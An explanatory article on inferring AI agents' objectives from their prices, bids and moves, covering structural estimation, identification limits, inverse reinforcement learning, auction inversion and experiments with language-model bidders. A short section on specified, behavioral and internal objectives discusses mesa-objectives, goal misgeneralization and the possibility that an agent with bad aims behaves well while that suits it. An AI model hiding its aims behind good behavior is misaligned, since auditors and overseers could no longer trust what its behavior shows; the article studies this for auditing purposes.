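# Inferring an AI Agent's Objectives from Its Strategic Behavior

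## Working backwards from choices to goals

Inferring an agent's objectives from its strategic behavior means using its bids, prices, offers or moves in dealings with others to work out what it was trying to achieve. Economists have studied people and firms this way for decades, since a firm's prices are usually easier to observe than its costs, and a bidder's bids are usually easier to observe than how much the bidder values the item. AI agents, meaning programs that choose and carry out actions on someone's behalf, raise the same problem. An outsider can often record the prices a pricing program sets without access to its code, training or instructions.

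In this literature, an objective is a ranking of outcomes. A payoff function represents this ranking by assigning higher numbers to better outcomes.

### A pricing game

A game consists of players, the actions available to them, and a payoff function for each player that depends on what everyone does. For example, two sellers, A and B, each set a price of 10 or 8 every morning without knowing the other's price. Each sells 50 units if both charge 10, and 60 if both charge 8. If the prices differ, the seller charging 8 sells 90 units and the one charging 10 sells 20. Each unit costs its seller 4, so a seller earns 6 per unit when charging 10 and 4 per unit when charging 8. Each seller's payoff is the day's profit.

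| | B charges 10 | B charges 8 |
|---|---|---|
| **A charges 10** | A earns 300, B earns 300 | A earns 120, B earns 360 |
| **A charges 8** | A earns 360, B earns 120 | A earns 240, B earns 240 |

A best response is the action that gives a player its highest payoff, given what the others do. If B charges 10, A earns 360 by charging 8 and 300 by charging 10. If B charges 8, A earns 240 by charging 8 and 120 by charging 10. Charging 8 is therefore A's best response either way, and the same is true for B. A Nash equilibrium (or just "equilibrium") is a pattern of play in which every player's action is a best response to the others' actions. Here it is the bottom right cell, where both charge 8. Both sellers would earn more if both charged 10 (the top left cell), but either could then gain 60 by cutting its price to 8.

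### Structural estimation

Suppose an outsider knows the sales figures but not the costs, and sees both sellers charge 8 every day. Structural estimation recovers the hidden cost in three steps.

1. Assume a form for the payoffs. A's payoff is profit, (price − c) × units, and the unit cost c is the only unknown.
2. Assume how the agent chooses. A plays a best response to B's price.
3. Find the payoffs under which the observed choice follows. Against a rival at 8, charging 8 earns A (8 − c) × 60 and charging 10 earns (10 − c) × 20. The first amount is at least as large as the second when c is 7 or less.

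The conclusion that A's cost is at most 7 depends on the two assumptions as much as on the prices. A seller that cared only about how many units it sold would also charge 8 every day, whatever its cost, and so would a seller that never reconsidered its price.

With more players and more unknowns, the third step becomes a computer search, and the analyst needs a score for each candidate. *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (2026) scores a candidate by the total amount that the players could have gained by each switching alone to a best response, averaged over the observations. Under a candidate cost of 7.5, A earns 30 a day at a price of 8 and could have earned 50 at a price of 10, so the candidate leaves an unexplained gain of 20. Under a candidate cost of 4, A could not have earned more by changing its price.

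An analyst needs a seller's payoffs to predict how it will respond when circumstances change, though extrapolating from past prices could be enough to forecast tomorrow's price. For example, a seller that charges 8 when its rival charges 8 could have a cost of either 4 or 6. If the rival raises its price to 10, a seller with a cost of 4 stays at 8, where its profit is 360 rather than 300, while a seller with a cost of 6 also moves to 10, where its profit is 200 rather than 180. Writing about economic policy in 1976, the economist Robert Lucas argued that decision rules change when the environment does, so a model fitted to the old rules will mislead. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) make the same point about machine learning in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*. Any payoffs that reproduce the observed behavior are enough for imitation, but predicting behavior in a new setting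 may require the agent's actual payoffs.

### What the data can settle

An agent that buys an item at a price of 5 but refuses it at 8 values it somewhere between 5 and 8. A million more offers at 5 and 8 would not narrow that range, but a single offer at 6 would. Identification is the question of whether unlimited data of a given kind would determine an unknown quantity, and it comes before any statistics. *A general theory of identification* (2020) distinguishes statistical inference, which concerns how to learn from data, from identification, which concerns what there is to learn from it.

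A quantity is point identified if only one value fits the data and the assumptions. Otherwise, the values that fit form the identified set, which runs from 5 to 8 for the buyer. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) defines partial identification, a term economists use, as the case where this set is larger than a single point but smaller than the quantity's logical range.

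Stronger assumptions narrow the set of possible goals but are less credible. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020) illustrates this with an open auction. Haile and Tamer assumed only that nobody bids more than the item is worth to them and that nobody lets a rival win at a price they would willingly beat. These assumptions bound the distribution of bidders' values. The textbook model also assumes that each bidder stays in until the price reaches their value, which makes the distribution point identified. Real bidders may skip bids or jump ahead, and the single distribution inferred from the model would then be wrong.

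Some ambiguity about A's payoffs remains however much data we have on its choices. If all of A's payoffs in the table doubled, or all rose by 100, A would make the same choices. Let u(a, b) be A's payoff from action a when B plays b, and replace it with k × u(a, b) + m, where k is a positive number and m is any constant. The difference in payoff between two actions a and a′ becomes k × [u(a, b) − u(a′, b)], which has the same sign as before, so the better action is still better. A's rent is a constant like m, so it cannot be inferred from any record of A's daily prices.

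The added amount may even vary with what the opponent does. In *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets*, Tewolde (2021) gives the example of a player who receives an extra 10 dollars whenever the opponent plays his third strategy. The player's own actions don't affect the bonus, so it cannot affect the player's choice. Tewolde also proves that, among transformations that act on each payoff separately, only these rescalings preserve best responses in every game. In a single round of simultaneous play, a pricing program that benefits from its rival's low prices therefore behaves exactly like one that is indifferent to them, so an auditor cannot tell the two apart by their behavior.

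Within a single game, many other payoff functions also fit. Raising A's payoff from 360 to 1,000 would not change what A does. A payoff of zero everywhere makes every action a best response, so it fits any equilibrium, as Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*. The pricing example ruled out these alternatives only because its first step defined the payoff as profit, with known prices and quantities.

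Decisions that unfold over time add a further ambiguity, even for an agent with no opponent. Someone who sees an agent choose an action cannot tell directly whether the action pays off at once or leads to a situation that pays off later. Cao and colleagues calculate how much remains undetermined even when the observer knows the agent's choice probabilities perfectly. With n situations and k actions in each, there are n × k unknown rewards. The probabilities in each situation must sum to one, so they supply only n × (k − 1) independent facts, which leaves n numbers undetermined. Observing choices made with the same rewards under two different discount factors (the weight the agent gives to the future), or in sufficiently different environments, determines the rewards except for a constant.

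Payoffs are also hard to infer from a finite record of play. Suppose that B always charges 8 and that A always plays an exact best response. If A never charges 10, its cost is at most 7. If A charges 10 even once in a million days, the two prices must be equally good for it, and its cost is exactly 7. No realistic record can distinguish these two cases, but the set of costs consistent with A's play shrinks from a range to a single value. Barbara and colleagues prove that, because of such jumps, in some cases no method can reliably estimate the set of fitting payoffs from samples of exact equilibrium play. Reliable estimation becomes possible if the analyst assumes a minimum frequency for every action a player uses at all, or lets players fall slightly short of the best response.

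### Three things called an objective

The word "objective" has three meanings in discussions of AI agents, and an agent can have a different objective in each sense.

The *specified objective* is what a designer wrote down, such as the reward in a training program or an instruction to maximize monthly profit. The *behavioral objective* is the payoff function that best predicts what the agent does. An *internal goal* is something the system represents internally and uses to select its actions. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call these the base objective, behavioral objective and mesa-objective in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) also distinguishes the behavior the designers wanted from the formula they used.

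Structural estimation and related methods recover the behavioral objective. Hubinger and colleagues define this as whatever a perfect version of inverse reinforcement learning, the machine-learning method for inferring rewards from behavior, would recover. A system can have a behavioral objective without representing any goal internally. Their example is a bottle cap, which behaves as if its objective were to behave like a bottle cap. Similarly, a lookup table of good prices could pass for a profit maximizer.

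Inferring the specified objective from the behavioral one requires evidence about how the agent was made, such as the reward code, the instructions, or a reason to believe that training instilled what the designers intended. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent rewarded for reaching a door in training mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, "reach a door" and "reach something red" predict the same behavior. They would predict different behavior in a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors. If the agent headed for the red objects, an observer who inferred "reach something red" would be right about the behavioral objective but wrong about the specified one.

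Showing that an agent has an internal goal requires evidence from inside the system. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that behavior is not enough, because an agent may fail at something for lack of ability rather than because it has other aims, and an agent with bad aims may behave well while that is useful to it. They had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, move through small grid mazes to a goal square. In some mazes they placed a key that opened nothing. The agent picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went toward it. A payoff function with a small bonus for keys would predict those detours, but nobody had specified such a bonus, and the detours alone do not show whether the network represents the key as worth having. The team therefore also trained small classifiers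 on the network's internal activity and recovered a rough map of the maze with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal.

Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, set a stricter standard. They count an internal state as a goal if it forms before the action, can produce the action by different means in different surroundings, and lasts while the action is under way. They studied a 32-billion-parameter coding model given a prompt that listed two to four sub-tasks. They could read out the next sub-task in plain English from 122 of the model's attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) more than 90% of the time, three tokens before the model began to write it. When they transplanted the same signal from a Python program into a C++ program, the model carried out the original operation in C++ in 96% of cases. This is good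 evidence that the model represented a goal, but the goal was modest, since the prompt had spelled out every sub-task and each lasted for a short stretch of code. A lasting aim, such as keeping prices high, would be much harder to identify this way.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that either approach measures anything objective. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger, and which goal it appears to have depends on how the observer chooses to describe it. They conclude that attributing a goal to a system only reports how well a formal model fits it. This is a strong objection to claims about internal goals. It is weaker against claims about behavioral objectives, which are already claims about fit, and weakest against narrow ones, such as the claim that a seller's prices are inconsistent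 with any cost above 7.

### Two traditions

Economists and computer scientists developed these methods separately. In economics, Paul Samuelson asked in 1938 what a consumer's purchases reveal about preferences, and in the 1970s Daniel McFadden built statistical models of choice among discrete options. Economists in industrial organization, who study markets and competition, applied the approach to firms. *Structural Econometric Modeling* (Reiss and Wolak, 2007) surveys that work, including its applications to market power and auctions. It cites James Rosse's 1970 method for estimating a firm's cost function without cost data, and the 2000 paper by Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong on estimating first-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid.

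The other tradition began in control engineering. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman asked whether an observer of an optimal controller could recover the cost function it minimizes. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought the problem into machine learning in 2000 as inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behavior instead of finding good behavior for a given reward. About a decade later, researchers extended it to several interacting agents, under names such as inverse game theory.

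The two fields now share much of their mathematics. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that both commonly arrive at softmax choice, a rule that makes better actions more likely but not certain. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) compares how each field explains this rule. Economists assume that the agent always picks its best option, but that part of its payoff is a private shock the analyst cannot see. Machine-learning researchers instead assume that the agent receives a bonus for keeping its behavior random.

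Economists and machine-learning researchers still use the method for different purposes. Economists mostly want to predict the effects of a change that nobody has tried. Rawat and Rust cite a study of Denmark, where the tax on new cars had long been among the world's highest and had varied little. The researchers inferred car owners' preferences under the existing tax and calculated that a lower car tax with a higher fuel tax would leave most citizens better off and raise more revenue. Machine-learning researchers mostly want a reward they can use to train a system. Google used 110 million trips to infer how travelers trade off time, distance and other features of a route, and improved its recommended routes by 16 to 24% on its own measure of quality. *Learning from Failures* (2025) applies the method to language models. It tries to reconstruct the incentives that shaped a model in training,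 and concentrates on the examples that a fitted reward gets wrong, because those rule out the most candidate rewards.

### Why strategic data are harder

A shopper facing a posted price has only that price to consider, but a seller in the pricing game has to consider what the other seller will charge. What A's price implies about its cost, c, therefore depends on what A expected B to do. If A charged 8 expecting B to charge 8, c is at most 7. If A charged 8 expecting B to charge 10, then (8 − c) × 90 must be at least (10 − c) × 50, so c is at most 5.5. The record includes B's actual price but not A's expectation, so it doesn't establish which limit applies.

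Assuming equilibrium fills this gap, because each player's action is then a best response to what the others actually do. But the assumption is demanding, since agents that are still learning fall short of it by an amount called regret, and others reason imperfectly. Some games also have several equilibria. For example, if both sellers had a cost of 6, it would be an equilibrium for both to charge 10 and also for both to charge 8.

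Fu, Tacchetti and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Strategic Structures in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that when the data come from an equilibrium, an analyst can simplify the inference by treating one player at a time. Holding the other players at their observed behavior turns each player's situation into a single-agent decision problem, which the analyst solves separately. The observed play is then at least approximately an equilibrium under the recovered payoffs. But infinitely many games share any given equilibrium, including games that are not rescalings of one another, and Fu and colleagues found that payoffs recovered this way can produce bad behavior against players absent from the data.

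Agents can also form expectations about each other's expectations. Rajcic and Søgaard put two mice in a maze with one piece of cheese. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other has to judge whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and an observer who wants to infer the second mouse's goal has to model that judgment too. The calculations grow quickly with the number of possible decisions, so much of the research has focused on settings with a unique equilibrium. These include several kinds of auction, in which the rules determine almost everything about a bidder's payoff except how much it values the item.

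## Reading a bidder's values from its bids

In a sealed-bid first-price auction, bidders submit their bids without seeing one another's, and the winner pays its own bid. A bidder that bids all the item is worth to it gains nothing by winning, so to make a profit it has to bid less, which auction theorists call shading. To recover the bidder's value from its bid, an outsider has to work out how much the bidder shaded.

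The same problem arises in markets designed for AI agents. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) proposes using first-price auctions to allocate the steps of a task among language-model agents. An agent's value for a step is the revenue it expects from its output minus its computing costs, and its bid is that value times a shading factor below 1. A bid of 30 could come from a value of 40 and a factor of 0.75, or from a value of 60 and a factor of 0.5.

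### From bids to values

Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong (2000), in *Optimal Nonparametric Estimation of First-price Auctions*, showed that a record of everyone's bids is enough to work out the shading. The record reveals how much competition each bidder faced, and a profit-seeking bidder shades less when competition is stiffer. Their method rests on one formula:

value = b + G(b) / [(n − 1) × g(b)]

Here b is the bid and n is the number of bidders. G(b) is the share of all bids at or below b, and g(b) is the density of bids at b, which measures how tightly bids cluster around that point. The second term is the amount by which the bidder shades its bid.

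The formula follows from asking whether a bidder would gain by bidding slightly more. Suppose a bidder with value v bids b. Each of its n − 1 rivals bids below b with probability G(b), so the bidder wins with probability G(b)ⁿ⁻¹ and its expected profit is (v − b) × G(b)ⁿ⁻¹. Now suppose it raises its bid by a tiny amount e.

1. It pays e more in every auction it would have won anyway, which costs e × G(b)ⁿ⁻¹ on average.
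2. It also wins some auctions it would have lost. The extra probability of winning is e × (n − 1) × G(b)ⁿ⁻² × g(b), and each extra win is worth v − b.
3. At the best bid, the cost and the gain are equal. Setting them equal and dividing gives v − b = G(b) / [(n − 1) × g(b)].

If two bidders' bids are each spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, a bid of 0.3 beats 60% of the other bidder's bids. The density of bids is 2 everywhere, so the value behind the bid is 0.3 + 0.6/2 = 0.6. At that value, the loss from bidding slightly more cancels the gain. Raising the bid to 0.31 costs an extra 0.01 in the 60% of auctions the bidder already wins, or 0.006 on average. It also wins another 2% of auctions at a profit of about 0.3 each, which adds about 0.006 on average. The same calculation at any other bid gives a value of twice the bid, so the bidders' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

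An analyst estimates G and g from the recorded bids, then applies the formula to each bid to get a distribution of values. Guerre and colleagues proved that the bids and the number of bidders determine this distribution without any assumption about its shape.

The method needs four other assumptions. Bidders must play an equilibrium. Their values must be independent and private, meaning that each bidder knows its own value, would not revise it after learning what others know, and has a value statistically unrelated to theirs. Bidders must be risk neutral, so that they care only about average profit. The number of bidders must also be known. An analyst who counted two bidders in the example when there were three would infer a value of 0.6 from a bid of 0.3, when the correct value is 0.3 + 0.6/4 = 0.45.

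Equilibrium can also be defined in more than one way. *An Equilibrium Model of the First-Price Auction with Strategic Uncertainty* (2022) replaces the standard equilibrium with one for bidders who are unsure how their rivals will bid, and proves that the bids determine the values under that theory too. An analyst can therefore recover a complete and precise distribution of values from the same bids under either theory, and needs grounds other than the bids to choose between them.

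Laboratory auctions allow a direct check on estimated values, because the experimenter assigns the true ones. In *Are Structural Estimates of Auction Models Reasonable?*, Bajari and Hortacsu (2003) used bids from human subjects to estimate values under four models: risk-neutral equilibrium, risk-averse equilibrium, learning, and a form of softmax choice. A slight modification of the risk-neutral method, allowing for differences between bidders, gave estimates they judged quite reasonable. This result for people in a laboratory may not hold for software, which could depart from equilibrium in other ways.

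### Different objectives behind the same bid

Risk neutrality is an assumption about the objective itself. Suppose the two bidders in the example are risk averse, and each one's payoff from winning is the square root of its surplus (its value minus its bid). Doubling the surplus then makes winning only about 1.4 times as good. Such a bidder gives up some surplus for a better chance of winning, so it shades its bid less than a risk-neutral bidder would, and the value behind any given bid is lower.

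The square root belongs to a family of payoffs in which a surplus of s is worth s to the power 1 − c. The number c measures risk aversion: it is 0 for a risk-neutral bidder and 0.5 for the square root. For this family the formula becomes

value = b + (1 − c) × G(b) / [(n − 1) × g(b)]

With c at 0.5, the bid of 0.3 implies a value of 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.45. Every value is now 1.5 times the bid, so values are spread evenly between 0 and 0.75. If bidders with those values and square-root payoffs played the auction, their bids would be spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, exactly as before. An observer could not distinguish the two cases from this auction's bids, however many were collected.

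A third objective could be to win as often as possible without paying more than the item is worth. An operator who cared about market share might give an agent this instruction. The agent would then bid its full value, so a bid of 0.3 would mean a value of 0.3, and values spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 would again produce the observed bids. As c approaches 1, the same family approaches this objective, because any positive surplus becomes as good as any other. Across the family, a bid of 0.3 is consistent with every value from 0.3 to 0.6, so an auditor could not tell from the bid whether the agent's profit on a win is zero, half the item's value, or something in between.

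Campo, Guerre and colleagues (2002), in *Semiparametric Estimation of First-Price Auctions with Risk Averse Bidders*, proved that the problem arises for any independent bids with a reasonably smooth distribution. Some value of c below 1 fits such bids, and so does every higher value below 1. A second common family of risk-averse payoffs, in which the bidder's caution doesn't depend on its wealth, also fits any such bids.

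The proof relies on the requirement that a higher bid correspond to a higher value. Under risk neutrality, the formula can violate this requirement because the shading term may fall faster than the bid rises, in which case the bids are inconsistent with the model. Assuming more risk aversion, by raising c, shrinks the shading term until the requirement holds. Allowing for risk aversion therefore lets the theory fit nearly any bids and removes the test that the risk-neutral version could fail.

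Donald and Paarsch had earlier reported that the c family was identified. Campo and colleagues traced the disagreement to Donald and Paarsch's assumption that all the candidate value distributions cover the same range. In the example, someone who knew that the highest possible value was 1 could rule out the square root. But the inferred risk attitude would then depend almost entirely on a guess about the highest value, so Campo and colleagues rejected that assumption.

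Risk aversion isn't the only possible explanation of high bids. Bidders may also be averse to ambiguity, so that when they don't know the odds they face, they prepare for bad ones. *Empirical Relevance of Ambiguity in First Price Auction Models* (2015) estimates both attitudes by assuming the c family for risk aversion and attributing whatever that family can't explain to ambiguity. If the true payoff function lies outside the family, this method will count some of the risk aversion as ambiguity aversion. Grundl (2023) argues that no alternative to the risk-neutral model has won general acceptance, and so uses only the fact that bidders bid at least as much as that model predicts. In the two-bidder example, this restriction and the rule that nobody bids above value put the bidder's value between 0.3 and 0.6.

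### Adding a third bidder

A bidder would respond differently to more competition under each of the three objectives. Suppose a third bidder joins, with values from the same distribution as the other two. When n bidders have values spread evenly from 0 upwards, a bidder in the c family bids (n − 1)/(n − c) of its value.

- Risk-neutral bidders go from bidding 1/2 of their value to 2/3. Their highest possible value is 1, so the highest bid rises from 0.5 to 0.667.
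- Square-root bidders go from 2/3 to 4/5. Their highest possible value is 0.75, so the highest bid rises from 0.5 to 0.60.
- Bidders that maximize wins were already bidding their full value, and the highest bid stays at 0.5.

| Objective | Value behind a bid of 0.3 | Range of values | Highest bid, two bidders | Highest bid, three bidders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average profit | 0.6 | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
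| Square root of surplus | 0.45 | 0 to 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| Wins, never paying above value | 0.3 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The highest bid, (2 − c)/(3 − c), is different for every c between 0 and 1, so the new bids determine c and therefore the values.

This method relies on an exclusion restriction, which is the assumption that something changes the bidders' incentives but not their values. Guerre, Perrigne and Vuong used the number of bidders in this way in *Nonparametric Identification of Risk Aversion in First-Price Auctions Under Exclusion Restrictions* (2009), and showed that risk aversion can then be identified without assuming the c family or any other formula for the payoff. Campo and colleagues had needed such a formula, but they made a weaker assumption about the values. If one chosen point of the value distribution, such as its maximum, is the same in two kinds of auction and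 the corresponding bids differ, then c is identified. They applied a version of this approach to US Forest Service timber auctions and found the bidders fairly risk averse.

This kind of inference takes a lot of data. Campo and colleagues proved that no estimator of risk aversion in their setting can converge as fast as an ordinary average. Halving the error of an average takes four times as many observations, while halving the error in the estimate of risk aversion takes between five and six times as many under the weakest smoothness condition they considered.

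In real markets the exclusion restriction can also be false, since better items attract more bidders. Suppose the third bidder came because the item was unusually good, and the highest value rose from 0.75 to 0.833. Square-root bidders would then bid up to 0.667, and an analyst who assumed the values were unchanged would call them risk neutral. The 2009 paper's solution is to find something else that affects how many bidders turn up but not what the item is worth to them. In *Identification and Estimation of Risk Aversion in First-Price Auctions*, Grundl and Zhu allow for features of the item that bidders see and the analyst doesn't, using several bids from each auction to account for them. Their method still gives valid bounds when the exclusion restriction fails but a weaker one holds. An auditor running a test auction is in a better position because it can assign the values and add bidders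 at random.

Changing the payment rule also separates values from risk attitudes. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid then affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so the best bid is its full value under all three objectives. The bidder that offered 0.3 in the first-price auction would now offer 0.6, 0.45 or 0.3, depending on its objective. Lu and Perrigne used a similar comparison between first-price and ascending auctions in 2008.

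This comparison requires bidders who know what the item is worth to them. Pease and Whitmeyer (2026), in *On Risk Aversion in Auctions*, show that greater risk aversion favors whichever bid exposes the bidder to less risk. When a bidder knows its value, the risk in a first-price auction is losing, and a higher bid makes that less likely. When the value stays uncertain until after the sale, winning is risky, and more risk-averse bidders bid less in a second-price auction. An analyst who overlooked that uncertainty would mistake their caution for low values.

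### Estimating values and risk attitudes together

Some recent work estimates both unknowns from a single market by finding a separate source of information for each. In *Identification and Estimation of Seller Risk Aversion in Ascending Auctions*, Gimenes, Qi and Srisuma (2026) study the seller's risk attitude. Bidders in an ascending auction stay in until the price reaches their value, so the researchers can infer the distribution of values from the winning bids. The seller chooses the reserve price, the lowest price at which it will sell. A high reserve may bring in more money but risks leaving the item unsold, so a more risk-averse seller sets a lower one. Given the distribution of bidders' values and the seller's own value for the item, the researchers can infer the seller's risk attitude from the reserve. In foreclosure auctions in São Paulo, sellers set lower reserves than risk-neutral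 sellers would have, and a model with risk-averse sellers fitted the data much better.

Continuous double auctions, in which buyers and sellers keep revising their offers and trade whenever two offers meet, are too complicated for a formula of this kind. In *Inferring Heterogeneous Private Valuations from Offline Market Data*, Qian and Yu (2026) used simulation instead. They trained a neural network on data from more than 9,000 experimental sessions to predict traders' next offers, and used it to build artificial markets. Then they trained a bidding agent in those markets to maximize a risk-adjusted profit, roughly the average profit minus a penalty proportional to its variance. Finally, they searched for the values and the risk parameter that would make the trained agent most likely to place the buyers' actual bids.

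The values Qian and Yu inferred were significantly closer to the true ones than those from earlier methods. In this market too, a cautious buyer bids more to secure a trade, so high bids can again mean either caution or a high value. The two can be distinguished by how a buyer revises its bids as the market moves, combined with the assumed formula for risk. Qian and Yu also rewarded the trained agent for varied and smooth bidding to imitate people better, so the method would need different adjustments for traders that are not people.

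### Language models as bidders

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2024, last revised in September 2026) offers evidence on how well AI agents meet the assumptions of the inversion. Shah, Zhu and colleagues ran more than 1,000 auctions among language models, testing five models across seven auction formats. Three were large models without extended reasoning: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The other two were GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before answering, and the much smaller Llama-3-8B.

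Three copies of the same model bid against each other in each auction. In the basic setting, each copy had a private value between 0 and 49, with all values equally likely. The prompt explained the rules and how the values had been chosen, and told each copy that its top priority was to maximize its expected profit. Each copy wrote a short plan and then a bid. The design guaranteed private, independent values and a known number of bidders, and the instruction specified risk neutrality, so only the models' behavior was in question.

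In equilibrium, a bidder bids two thirds of its value in this first-price auction and its full value in the second-price auction. Shah and colleagues measured the average distance between actual and theoretical bids as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. The directions in the table exclude bids within 2% of the theoretical bid.

| Model | First-price: distance from theory | Direction | Second-price: distance from theory | Direction |
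|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.6% | 86% too high | 8.7% | 81% too low |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1% | 98% too high | 9.7% | 67% too high |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1% | 90% too high | 3.0% | all too low |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1% | no bids outside 2% | 0.2% | one bid, too low |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2% | 82% too low | 54.9% | 94% too low |

The inversion would recover GPT-5-mini's assigned values almost perfectly, but it would overstate those of the three large models without extended reasoning by about a quarter. With three bidders and evenly spread bids, the formula multiplies each bid by 1.5, so a bid 27% above equilibrium produces a value estimate that is 27% too high. The inversion would underestimate most of Llama's values.

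GPT-4o bids about 85% of its value in the first-price auction, as would a risk-averse bidder with a risk-aversion parameter c near 0.65. But risk aversion doesn't explain why GPT-4o tends to bid below its value in the second-price auction, where a risk-averse bidder that knows its value would bid the full amount. A goal of maximizing wins doesn't explain this either. Gemini's bids are more compatible with risk aversion, since three quarters of its second-price bids were within 2% of its value. The two models would look nearly identical from their first-price bids alone.

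*Engineering Simplicity* (2026) gives a simpler account of GPT-4o, based on its bids under first-price, second-price and third-price rules. The bids average between 82% and 88% of value under all three, and the model's written plans mention an intention to shade (bid below value) in 66%, 68% and 60% of cases respectively. Shading is right under the first-price rule but a mistake under the second-price rule, so GPT-4o seems to be applying one habit regardless of the rule. Other plans follow different rules of thumb. With a value of 14, GPT-4o planned to bid slightly above its value to maximize its profit, and bid 14.5. With a value of 17, a Gemini model planned to bid "a fraction of my value" and bid 8.5, exactly half.

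Such a habit could also mislead an analyst who relies on the exclusion restriction. If bidders always bid 85% of their value, their bids won't change when a third bidder joins, and the analyst will conclude that they maximize wins. That conclusion would be wrong even though their values had stayed the same, because the method treats any failure to respond to incentives as evidence about the objective. An auditor needs several kinds of change to catch this. Adding a bidder and switching the payment rule together would expose a fixed habit, since no objective in the c family predicts the same fraction of value in every case.

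The wording of the rules also affected bids. Shah and colleagues described the second-price auction to some bidders as a rising clock, with the sealed bid serving as an automatic exit price, but kept the rules and payoffs the same. GPT-4o's average shortfall fell from 11.8% of the average value to 6.2%, while Gemini's rose from 5.0% to 9.3%. An inversion uses only the rules and the bids, so these changes would appear as changes in the bidders' inferred values.

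Practice did not help either. When GPT-4o played 15 rounds and saw the results of earlier ones, its average distance from the first-price equilibrium was 25.2% in both the first five rounds and the last five.

Language models may also not be risk neutral when they sell. Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy*, had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet set reserve prices between 0 and 100 in second-price auctions, with 40 simulated sellers per model and 60 rounds each. The bidders' values came from one of two known distributions, and the reserves that maximize average profit are about 42 for one and 63 for the other. The models' average reserves were 16, 23 and 18, and human subjects averaged 27. All of them look risk averse by the reasoning that Gimenes and colleagues applied to foreclosure sales. Instructions to seek or avoid risk moved the models'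 reserves in the expected direction, so their apparent risk attitude depends partly on the prompt. The low default could also come from some other habit, and we can't tell which from the reserves alone.

Most of these models are one or two generations old, and inferring values from bids should work better on newer ones. GPT-5-mini bid close to equilibrium in every private-value auction for which Shah and colleagues recorded its bids, and *Engineering Simplicity* reports that newer frontier models derive the optimal bid formally or simply assert that truthful bidding is best. But GPT-5-mini's bids were 30% away from theory in first-price auctions where the item had the same unknown value for everyone and each bidder received only a noisy estimate of it. The winner of such an auction tends to be the bidder with the most optimistic estimate, and bidders who ignore this lose money. GPT-4o's average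 loss when it won grew from 2.54 with four bidders to 5.55 with seven.

Auctions for AI work may well have such a common element. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions*, an agent's value for a step depends on what other agents will later bid for its output, and all the bidders share this uncertainty. They would then lack the independent private values that the formula requires, however well they reason.

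An auditor who can choose the auction format can read values more easily from an ascending clock auction. The price rises in small steps, and each bidder decides at every step whether to stay or leave. A bidder should leave when the price reaches its value, so the auditor can read the value directly from the exit price, without any inversion. GPT-4o's exit prices were within 1% of theory on average, while its sealed second-price bids, with values drawn from the same distribution, were off by 10.7%. The auction doesn't reveal the winner's value, because the winner never leaves. GPT-5-mini stated the correct strategy but never completed the step-by-step procedure, so it produced no data.

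An auditor who has only sealed bids can instead relax the assumption that bidders make exact best responses. A bidder that offers 85% of its value against two rivals doing the same earns about 27% less, on average, than it would by offering two thirds. By assuming only that such losses stay below some limit, the auditor can infer a range of possible values from the bids. This approach can also work for bidders that are still learning.

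## Inferring a range of values from bidders that are still learning

The formula that turns a first-price bid into a value works only if the bidder has found its best response. A program that adjusts its bids over time may not have found it yet, and may never settle on one bid. Advertising auctions are the main example. Search engines such as Google and Bing auction the space beside their results for each search, and many advertisers use software to update their bids. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, observes that these bids often move in cycles and do not look like an equilibrium.

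*Econometrics for Learning Agents* (Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2015) explains why equilibrium is a doubtful assumption here. Best responses can be hard to compute, and competitors and search terms keep changing. There may also be several equilibria, in which case an analyst has to guess which one the bidders reached. Under standard assumptions, no algorithm, including a simple learning rule, can quickly find an equilibrium in every two-player game.

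Learning programs can also cycle forever. If two programs playing rock-paper-scissors take turns switching to the best response to the other's last move, they repeat the same six pairs of moves. Each plays rock, paper and scissors equally often in the long run, but in every round one of them loses and would have done better with another move.

### Regret

Nekipelov and colleagues replace equilibrium with a weaker assumption, that the agent has low regret. Regret is how much more the agent would have earned per round with the best single fixed action, chosen in hindsight. Over n rounds,

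regret = (1/n) × [maxₐ Σₜ u(a, t) − Σₜ u(aₜ, t)]

u(a, t) is the payoff that action a would have earned in round t, and aₜ is the action the agent took. The first sum is what the best fixed action would have earned, and the second is what the agent earned. The two rock-paper-scissors programs have zero regret in the long run, because any fixed move would also have won as often as it lost. An agent that varies its actions skilfully can have negative regret, by earning more than any fixed action would have.

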